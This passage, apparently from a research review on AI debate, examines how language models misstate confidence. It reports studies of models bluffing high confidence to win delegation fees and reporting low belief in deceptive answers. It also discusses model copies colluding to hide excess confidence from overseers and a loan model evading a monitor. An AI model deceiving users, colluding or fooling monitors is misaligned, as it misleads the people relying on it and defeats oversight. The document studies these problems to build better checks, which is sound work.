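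Its payoff estimates support this reading. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at about 68% on average. When nothing could harm its reputation, it estimated that it would receive less than half of the next round's fee, although it was certain to receive all of it. Its choices were sensible given these mistaken estimates. When they favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might therefore bluff more.

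Under-reporting occurred in only 1–3% of easy tasks. This barely tests the theory of under-reporting, because the model almost never created the conditions in which under-reporting could be advantageous.

### Real questions

The researchers also gave GPT-OSS-120B real multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence, and once as a strategic agent in the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

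| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence when right | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, mostly because its accuracy fell by about 6 points, while its confidence rose by about 3.5. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy fell. Most of the drop remained when they shortened the game's prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

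The loss of information is clearer. In reply to the plain request, the model was 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the game halved that difference. The game also made the reports much cruder, with more than half at exactly 100%, although the model could give any number to three decimal places.

The model reported at least 60% confidence in the game on 65% of the questions where it had first stated less than 60%. Some of these increases could be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. The first answer is also only an estimate of what the model believes, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the incentive from error as cleanly as the one with known probabilities.

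### What the exaggeration costs the user

To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues applied the model's bluffing rates from the experiment with known probabilities to the whole two-round game. They compared the result with what the user would gain from an agent that always told the truth. A user who believes every report loses 68% of that gain, or 85% with the most manipulative version of the prompt.

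A bluff harms the user if she believes it. She gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, but loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one.

She could protect herself by learning how often the agent bluffs, but that recovers only 29% of the loss. She cannot recover the rest because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Suppose she knows the agent is strategic and less able, with about 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones in every 100. At the model's average rates, it reports high confidence on nearly all the easy tasks and about 45 of the hard ones. A task with a high report then has only a 36% chance of success, so she should refuse them all. This avoids the agent's failures on hard tasks, but she also has to do the 20 easy ones herself because, unlike an honest agent, this one doesn't identify them for her.

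A larger share of able agents reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic and fewer than 64% are able, a user who believes their reports would be better off with no agent. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the benefit that honest reporting would have given her.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second round, as the theory predicts. They also applied an able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. When they later told the model that it was a less able agent, using a different prompt and 20 of the situations, it bluffed 11 points less often. The losses may therefore be somewhat overstated.

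### An opponent who can answer

Nobody contradicts the agent in the Confidence Game. The user can catch a bluff only by delegating to the agent and seeing it fail, and even then she can't be sure, because honest agents fail too. In a debate, the opponent can attack the argument behind a high confidence number before the judge decides, which is partly why Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state their confidence. A debater who gives a false number could then lose the debate immediately, even if nobody ever learns the answer to the question.

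This protection works only if the opponent can find the weakness and the judge can recognise it. The opponent can't find the weakness in an obfuscated argument, and a judge who is impressed by confidence may side with the bluffer even after the opponent points the weakness out.

Facing an opponent also gives a debater a new reason to exaggerate. The agent in the Confidence Game has no rival, so it loses a fee only when the user decides to do the work herself. Debaters compete for a single verdict, so if confidence sways the judge, an honest debater is at a disadvantage against one that exaggerates. The 56% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often debaters would bluff, since an opponent could make bluffing either riskier or more tempting.

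## Believing an answer and standing behind it: separate reports from deceptive models

A debater can state a high confidence without exaggerating if it takes "How confident are you?" to be about its argument rather than its answer. A defence lawyer may think a client is probably guilty and still be ready to defend every step of the case for acquittal. If commitment means how firmly a speaker says it would defend a claim, the lawyer is strongly committed to the client's innocence despite having little belief in it.

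The probabilities that opposite answers are true must total at most 100% to fit a single distribution. Commitments can total more, because both sides of a close question can have a strong case. Two debaters who each report 85% commitment therefore don't contradict each other. Commitment also differs from the probability of winning, since a debater with a strong case may still expect to lose to a stronger one.

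Models will defend positions they don't hold. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model and let the model choose a side. The models often chose the side the judge was likely to favor, but rarely argued against their own opinions without the description. They were more persuasive when arguing for their own opinions, yet GPT-5 rated their arguments against those opinions as clearer and more relevant. A debater that bases its confidence on the quality of its argument could therefore sincerely report a high number for a side it thinks is wrong.

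### Asking two questions instead of one

In a 2026 experiment, researchers had language models answer a question, write a short defence of the answer and then give two ratings. The commitment rating was how confidently the model could defend the answer if challenged, based on whether its reasoning was coherent and persuasive. The belief rating was the probability it gave that the answer was factually correct. Each scale had ten options, which the researchers converted to percentages from 5% to 95%.

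The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime has 100 dilemmas, each with an ethical and an unethical option. The 300 DeceptionBench scenarios give the model a reason to mislead someone, such as a job selling counterfeits of a luxury brand. The 334 MASK prompts concern known facts and disinformation.

The researchers gave each model five instructions: answer normally, answer as persuasively as possible, give a false answer plainly, give a false answer that seemed honest, and give a false answer that seemed honest with maximum certainty. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the model was trying to mislead someone. Honest mistakes and openly harmful answers didn't count as attempts to mislead.

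The table gives average ratings on MASK. All the rows except the first cover answers that the monitor judged deceptive.

| Instruction | Qwen commitment | Qwen belief | GLM commitment | GLM belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally (answers not judged deceptive) | 63.1% | 71.4% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| Answer normally | 46.2% | 25.5% | 56.8% | 26.0% |
| Be persuasive | 61.2% | 39.3% | 57.6% | 38.9% |
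| Give a false answer plainly | 35.1% | 7.8% | 34.1% | 8.7% |
| Give a false answer that seems honest | 43.6% | 7.7% | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| The same, with maximum certainty | 70.0% | 5.9% | 59.1% | 11.4% |

Under normal instructions, belief and commitment were both lower for deceptive answers than for the others, but belief was much lower. When the researchers asked for maximum certainty, commitment rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, while average belief changed by at most 3.5 points. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers rose from 43.8% to 85.0%, and its belief in them fell from 7.3% to 5.4%.

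Qwen and GLM also showed this gap when nobody had asked for a false answer. On DeceptionBench and MASK, their average commitment to deceptive answers exceeded their average belief in them by 3 to 31 points. For their other answers, average commitment was no higher than average belief. GPT-OSS didn't follow this pattern. It seldom deceived without being asked to, and when it did, its average belief in the answer was still between 67% and 78%.

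Some of the low belief ratings are hard to interpret. In the counterfeit scenario, Qwen suggested describing the product's luxurious look so that customers would assume it was genuine. It rated this answer 75% for commitment and 5% for belief. But a sales strategy isn't true or false in the way a factual claim is, so the 5% may express disapproval of the advice. Asking about belief makes more sense in a debate about a fact.

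### Re-scoring an answer in a fresh context

A model asked for a false answer might report low belief just because the instruction implies that the answer is false. To test this, the researchers opened a new chat and showed the same model only the question and its final answer, without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings.

On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's and GPT-OSS's average belief in the false answers they had produced on request was still 5.0% to 5.4%, almost the lowest possible. On the other two benchmarks, belief usually rose by 6 to 16 percentage points in the new chat, but only to between 7% and 27%. When nobody had requested a falsehood, Qwen's and GLM's belief was 16% to 56% in their deceptive answers and 77% to 81% in their other answers.

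The original instruction had some influence. Some of Qwen's answers to requests for a falsehood were not deceptive, for example because it refused or openly labelled the answer as wrong. Its average belief in these answers ranged from 6% to 57% in the original chat and from 47% to 94% in the new one.

An overseer could have copies with no assigned side re-score the debaters' answers in the same way. This would remove the pressure of the role, but it would also lose any evidence the debaters found in their private reasoning.

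### Commitment and readers

The researchers also showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the models' ratings, and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking. They chose the answer with the higher reported commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (78.7%), excluding ties.

This doesn't show that commitment itself persuaded them. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version the researchers had trained to choose unethical options, so the answers differed in content and wording too.

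That training also raised Qwen's average commitment rating under normal instructions by about 10 points on DeceptionBench and MASK, though the training examples contained no confidence ratings. Its average belief rating hardly changed. Training debaters to win might similarly raise the confidence they express without changing how likely they say their answers are to be true.

### Detecting deception from low reported belief

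If models report low belief in their deceptive answers, an overseer can treat a low number as a warning. The researchers measured how well this works with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, this is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer has a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

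Suppose a model reports beliefs of 5%, 15% and 65% in three deceptive answers, and 55% and 85% in two non-deceptive ones. There are six ways to pair a deceptive answer with a non-deceptive one. The deceptive answer has the lower number in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The best result was 0.99, for GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime. That test combined all five instructions, three of which asked for false answers, so the score partly reflects how well reported belief reveals which instruction the model received. The results for unprompted deception, where no instruction asked for a falsehood, are more relevant to an overseer:

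| Model and benchmark | AUROC from low belief | AUROC from low commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.677 | 0.543 |

The headline figure for unprompted deception is 0.89, slightly above the highest value in the table. Belief was a better signal than commitment in every case. For Qwen and GLM, it was also better than the gap between belief and commitment.

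A test with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if deception is rare. A test that catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have an AUROC of about 0.88 under common statistical assumptions. If 5% of answers were deceptive, it would flag 4% of all answers correctly and 19% wrongly, so only about one in six flagged answers would be deceptive.

The scores also depend on the monitor's labels. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels, but labels from Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same instructions, matched the monitor's on only 70% of 600 answers. The monitor's labels also weren't fully independent of the belief ratings. The researchers hid the final ratings from the monitor, but it could read the model's reasoning, and in one published example GPT-OSS had already written in its reasoning that its answer was "almost certainly incorrect".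 The researchers told the monitor not to infer deception from low reported belief, but such remarks may still have affected its labels and inflated the scores.

A reported belief is not direct evidence of what a model believes. Some specially trained models reported an average belief of more than 80% in their false answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) warn that models trained to say false things may not believe those things are false, and that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about model beliefs.

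### Models that bet against their own predictions

A model's words and choices can also disagree without any deceit. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured seven models' confidence in future events, then gave them market odds and $100 to bet. Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance and the market gives it 60%. A bet that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents but is worth 80 cents by the model's own estimate, so the model should buy it. The model might reasonably lower its estimate after seeing the market's odds, but it should still bet the same way as long as the estimate stays above 60%.

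The models often bet against the side their confidence favoured. None bet with it more than 79% of the time in any setting, and several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against it more than half the time. Most of the models understood the task, since six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin. When the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings, the models mostly stayed on the same side, so their bets weren't random.

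Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. The models generally defended answers more when they were more confident in them, but they sometimes dropped answers they were confident in and defended ones they had little confidence in. This matters for the commitment ratings because they record only how firmly a model says it would defend an answer. The researchers who collected those ratings didn't test this by challenging the answers.

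Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever the model acts on, or the model may have no stable confidence to measure. A debater that states 80% and then acts as if its chances were 40% may therefore not be hiding anything. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that, in a game with hidden information, a model's stated belief can conflict with its move even when it states the belief as it makes the move.

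The models that Pal and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the mismatch seems to be smaller in the best recent ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields. In one field, the cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single underlying belief, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well, putting pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of this belief.

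Confidence also appears to influence choices directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models the option of not answering. When they strengthened the internal confidence signal in one model, Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less often, and when they weakened the signal, it abstained more often.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test whether a debater's stated probability leaves out information the debater has. Suppose a debater states 60% confidence in each of its answers to 200 questions and, in a separate chat, chooses to bet on half of them. If it is right on 75% of the questions it bet on and 45% of the others, its bets contain information that the 60% doesn't. The test can't show whether the debater withheld that information deliberately, and it requires questions with known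 answers.

### One debate with two totals

In an invented debate, Alice argues that a recent software change took down a company's website, and Bob argues that it did not. The outage began a minute after the change. Bob can point to an earlier hardware alarm and has a reply to each of Alice's objections, but he thinks the timing is probably not a coincidence. The overseer asks each debater both questions.

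| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 90% | 80% | 170% |
| Truth probability | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Both debaters think there is a 70% chance that the change caused the outage, and both think they can defend their assigned side well.

If the overseer had asked only "How confident are you?", the total would have depended on how each debater understood the question. It would have been 170% if both gave their commitment and 100% if both gave a truth probability. If Alice gave her commitment and Bob his truth probability, it would have been 120%, and if Alice gave her truth probability and Bob his commitment, 150%. The excess over 100% could range from zero to 70 points without either debater changing their mind or misreporting anything.

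The overseer also gets a different impression of the debate from each question. Alice leads by only 10 points on commitment but by 40 on truth probability. Bob's commitment exceeds his belief by 50 points, a larger gap than Qwen and GLM averaged in their unprompted deceptive answers. Yet Bob is defending his assigned side, and he has told the overseer that it is probably wrong.

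## Can an excess reveal strategic misreporting? An audit worked through

Suppose Alice argues that a new battery design meets a fire-safety standard and Bob argues that it doesn't. An overseer asks each, "How confident are you?", and each says 80%. The total is 160%, an excess of 60 points, and the overseer wants to know whether either debater is exaggerating on purpose. The audit's numbers are hypothetical, except those from a named study.

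Say that 10% of debaters misreport strategically and that an excess appears in 90% of their debates. The other debaters are sincere but often overconfident, so an excess appears in 85% of theirs. Out of 1,000 debaters, 90 of the 100 strategic ones would show an excess, and so would 765 of the 900 others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a debater with an excess is strategic is

90 / (90 + 765) ≈ 10.5%.

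The overseer started at 10%, so the excess is almost no evidence about motive. The 85% is plausible, since all 60 debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran between different models ended with an excess.

A sign that appears in 60% of strategic debaters and only 10% of others would be far more useful. It would pick out 60 strategic debaters and 90 others, raising the chance that a debater who shows it is strategic from 10% to 40%. Adding the excess as evidence would raise that chance only to 41%, even if the two are independent. If only 1% of debaters were strategic instead of 10%, the same sign would raise the chance to about 6%.

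### Comparisons that could supply a better sign

To find such a sign, the overseer can change one thing at a time and see whether the 80% changes too. The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole excess.

| Change | Different private evidence | High numbers for any claim | Sincere bias towards own side | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about truth and winning separately | Both high | Both high | Both high | High where a high number pays |
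| Two copies with no side read the transcript | Total near 100% | Total well above 100% | Total near 100% | Total near 100% |
| Alice argues Bob's side | She gives it 20% | She gives it 80% | She gives it 80% | She gives it 80% |
| Hide the number from the judge | No change | No change | No change | Number falls |
| Pay more for accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change | Number falls |

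The easiest comparison is to ask separately about truth and winning, which tests a fifth explanation, that the debaters understood the question differently. In the audit, Alice gives her side an 80% chance of being correct and a 75% chance of winning, and Bob's answers are similar, so the wording doesn't explain the excess. A low probability of being correct would have been a warning sign, but models trained to answer falsely can still report high belief, as Asad, Obadinma and colleagues found in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026).

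Next, the overseer shows the transcript to two fresh copies of the model that aren't assigned a side. One gives Alice's side a 52% chance of being correct and the other gives Bob's side 51%, so the model doesn't give a high number to just any claim. The copies need to read both sides' speeches because Carro and colleagues found that when judges heard only one advocate, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell.

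The overseer then gives the copies Alice's private notes, and later Bob's. If Alice's notes raised a copy's confidence in her side to 80%, and Bob's notes raised a copy's confidence in his side to 80%, the debaters' different evidence would explain the whole excess. In the audit, neither set of notes changes a copy's confidence by more than 3 points.

Swapping sides is another way to test this. In a new debate, Alice has no memory of the first and argues that the battery fails the standard. She gives that side 78%, so her implied probability that the battery passes has dropped from 80% to 22%. The evidence is the same, so the number evidently comes from the assignment. But people given a side at random also become sincerely more confident in it, so the swap can't separate sincere bias from strategic misreporting.

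### Who can see the number

Hiding the number from the judge could tell them apart, because a debater can't impress a judge by exaggerating a number the judge never sees. Prasad and Nguyen's models bet about the same in public as in private, but this is weak evidence about whether they would bluff a judge, because the jury read transcripts with all the bets removed. No published study appears to have tested this, or run the other four comparisons, on AI debaters.

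Prasad and Nguyen also had another model compare each bet with the debater's private reasoning. Among public bets, 20.4% were too high or too low for the reasoning when it included a number, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. They take this as a sign that debaters adjust their bets strategically when the bets are public. Private bets are a better comparison, and when the reasoning included a number, the bet was higher than the reasoning supported nearly as often in private cases (14.8%) as in public ones (15.7%).

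Two of the published scratchpads do read like strategy. One debater thought the contest was very close but bet more than 50 "in order to show how confident I am". Another expected its copy to bet high and decided to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". The maximum bet was probably a mistake. Under the rules Prasad and Nguyen describe, a winner gets back its own stake and takes the loser's, so a debater's own bet affects only how much it can lose, and the best bet is zero. An overseer who looked only for the most profitable false number would miss a debater like this one.

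In the audit, Alice says 80% when the judge will see her number and 60% when only the overseer will. This gap could be the sign that appears in 60% of strategic cases and 10% of others. The 10% allows for sincere debaters whose answers change for another reason, such as a model writing more assertively when an audience is mentioned.

### Changing what accuracy is worth

The last comparison needs questions with known answers, so that the overseer can pay for accurate truth probabilities. Suppose Alice's real estimate is p, and each extra point of stated confidence r is worth the same amount to her because it sways the judge. If β is the weight on accuracy and γ the value of confidence, she chooses r to maximise

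γr − β(r − p)²,

and her best report is

r = p + γ/(2β).

Doubling β, the reward for accuracy, halves the exaggeration. If Alice's real estimate is 50% and she says 80%, doubling β should bring her down to 65%. The overseer can also work backwards. If her report falls from 80% to 65%, half the exaggeration was 15 points, so the full exaggeration was 30 points and her real estimate is 50%.

A sincere debater might also change its answer, since a larger payment could make it think harder. A payment described in a prompt may have little effect on a model that learned to exaggerate in training, in which case the overseer would have to train two versions with different weights on accuracy and compare them. Telling the debater its true chances is a cleaner test. Arghal and colleagues did this and found that a model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

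If Alice's number falls in both of the last two comparisons, the chance that she is strategic rises to 80%, provided the two drops are independent and equally strong evidence. They probably aren't independent, because a model that is sensitive to any mention of judges and payments could show both drops without having a hidden estimate.

### A habit or a calculation

A debater whose stated confidence depends on the reward may have learned a habit rather than be misreporting strategically. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare telling the two apart to interpreting animal behaviour. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

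They raise the same doubt about a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal its reasons or have picked up a reflex.

An overseer could try the sceptical owner's test on Alice by telling her that this judge distrusts high numbers. She should lower her number if she is choosing it to persuade the judge, but keep saying 80% if that is a habit from training.

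Smith and colleagues discuss two further complications. A model told to play a part may treat everything it says as part of the performance, so a debater might answer the confidence question in character. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case Alice's 80% would be sincere while she has the role. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because ordinary retraining can probably correct a reflex, but a model that deceives deliberately might also try to get around the retraining.

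### Misreports that still add up to 100%

The check cannot detect misreporting if both debaters say 50% whatever they believe, or if one inflates its stated confidence by as much as the other deflates its own.

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate on such numbers easily. The debater that bet the maximum did so because its opponent "has the same logic as I do". Two copies could use the same reasoning to settle on 50% each without communicating.

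Rewarding debaters for accuracy can even encourage them to hide an excess. Suppose Alice and Bob are each sincerely 80% confident of being right, and the overseer gives each a Brier score, where lower is better. If they report honestly, the one who is right scores 0.04 and the one who is wrong scores 0.64, for a total of 0.68. If they both say 50%, each scores 0.25, so the excess disappears and their total falls to 0.50 whoever is right. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, explain that forecasters who disagree can always gain jointly by misreporting like this when a strictly proper rule scores each of them separately. The one who turns out to be right scores worse than by being honest, so the two have to share the gain, unless they are copies trained on their combined reward.

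With two debaters, a simple fix is to reward each one with the difference between its own score and its opponent's. The rewards then always sum to zero, so the pair can't gain by colluding. Each debater still does best by reporting honestly, because its report can't affect its opponent's score. Neyman and Roughgarden extend the idea to larger groups, but *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) notes that members of a larger group can still collude to raise their expected rewards.

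### Penalising the total

An overseer who doesn't have the correct answers to score against might penalise both debaters for any excess over 100%. Suppose Bob honestly says 30% and Alice, whose real estimate is 70%, says 95%. The total is 125%, so the overseer penalises both for an excess that Alice created. Bob can avoid the penalty only by dropping to 5%.

Adding a score for accuracy doesn't fully protect him. If Bob's penalty is his squared distance from his real estimate plus the square of the excess, he minimises

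(r − 0.30)² + (r − 0.05)²,

and his best report is 17.5%. The joint penalty has made an honest debater understate its confidence.

A similar problem in economics is the divide-the-dollar game, in which two players each demand a share of a dollar. They get what they ask for if the demands total no more than a dollar, and nothing otherwise. Rachmilevitch (2016) points out in *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games* that any split of the dollar can be an equilibrium. If one player is sure to demand 95 cents, the other can do no better than ask for 5. Debaters would be in much the same position if high confidence impressed the judge but any excess cancelled the benefit. The more stubborn debater would then get the higher number.

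One repair is to punish only the greedier player. Rachmilevitch studied a family of games that do this. In all but the most lenient of them, the only equilibrium is for both players to ask for exactly half. An even split is a fair way to divide a dollar, but a debater who reports 50% regardless of the evidence gives the overseer no information.

### Scoring each debater against the verdict

The overseer can avoid the unfairness by scoring each debater's win probability separately against the judge's verdict. Bob's score for an honest 30% then doesn't get worse when Alice says 95%. If her real chance of winning is 70%, the exaggeration worsens her own average Brier score by 0.0625.

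The drawback is that debaters learn to predict the judge. Prasad and Nguyen designed their motions to be balanced, but in their debates between different models, the jury chose the opposition 71.7% of the time. A debater could say 72% whenever it opposed a motion and 28% whenever it proposed one, without reading the debate. Its average Brier score would be about 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the confidences of two such debaters would add up to exactly 100%.

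A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges were right after 67% to 77% of debates, depending on how confident they had been beforehand. Scoring stated confidences against those verdicts would reward debaters for predicting the judges' mistakes as well as their correct decisions.

Scoring against the verdict also requires hiding the debaters' confidences from the judge. Models that disagree seem to be swayed by stated confidence. According to *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), the outcome depends heavily on which model states the higher confidence. Suppose a debater who says 60% would win 60% of the time, and each additional 10 points of stated confidence adds 4 points to its chance of winning. If it says 80%, it wins 68% of the time, so its report is 12 points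 too high. Its expected Brier score still improves from 0.240 to 0.232, because a more predictable verdict is easier to score well on.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under every strictly proper rule, the best-scoring report is dishonest for some ways a forecast can influence its outcome. In their simulations, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 points. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the overseer likes, but hiding the debaters' confidences from the judge is simpler.

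### Peer prediction

Peer prediction needs neither a verdict nor an answer key. It pays people for answers that help to predict what others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant earns

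ln P(first answer, given the second answer) − ln P(first answer).

In the earlier example with two private clues, Alice's and Bob's clues are each right 80% of the time, so they match 68% of the time. When Alice reports her clue, the expert's probability that Bob will report the same answer rises from 50% to 68%. She earns 0.31 if he does and loses 0.45 if he doesn't, for an average gain of 0.07. If she reported the opposite of her clue, she would lose 0.21 on average, and if she ignored it and guessed, she would lose 0.07.

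Qiu and colleagues show that if everyone has the same prior, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher payoff. With different priors, this still holds approximately if there are enough participants and experts.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Such judges did worse than guessing at recognising honesty in models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

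Peer prediction doesn't fit a debate directly, because the rules decide which answer each debater defends. The overseer would have to ask for the debaters' own opinions before assigning sides, or ask copies that have read the same private evidence. Collusion is also a problem, because if Alice and Bob both reverse their clues, their answers still match 68% of the time and each still gains 0.07. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a participant who lies alone, and the researchers leave collusion to future work. Copies that share a mistaken belief would earn the same reward without colluding.

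### A cheap screen or a lie detector

The best argument for the adding-up check is that it takes almost no money or computation. Prasad and Nguyen spent about $13 on all their debates, and the check itself is one addition. By comparison, Qiu and colleagues needed 20 to 80 hours of processor time to run peer prediction on 37,000 questions. If the total averages 160% over many debates, the stated confidences are unfit to use as probabilities, whatever the cause. A change in the average can be even more informative. If it jumps from 120% to 150% after a training run that changed the rewards, the overseer knows when to run the comparisons that take more resources.

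It is less useful for choosing which individual debaters to investigate. At the audit's rates, the overseer would have to investigate 855 of the 1,000 debaters, and the 145 left out would include 10 of the strategic ones.

Using the check to detect strategic misreporting would wrongly flag 765 debaters and correctly flag 90. Even the much better sign would flag 90 sincere debaters along with 60 strategic ones. Debaters that coordinated their numbers would avoid detection, and punishing an excess would give the others a reason to learn to coordinate.

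Nobody knows the real rates either. To measure them, an overseer would need debates in which it already knew who was misreporting on purpose, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough trustworthy examples of strategic deception. Researchers could produce plenty of examples by instructing models to lie, but a sign that reveals misreporting in those models might not reveal it in a model that had its own reason to exaggerate.
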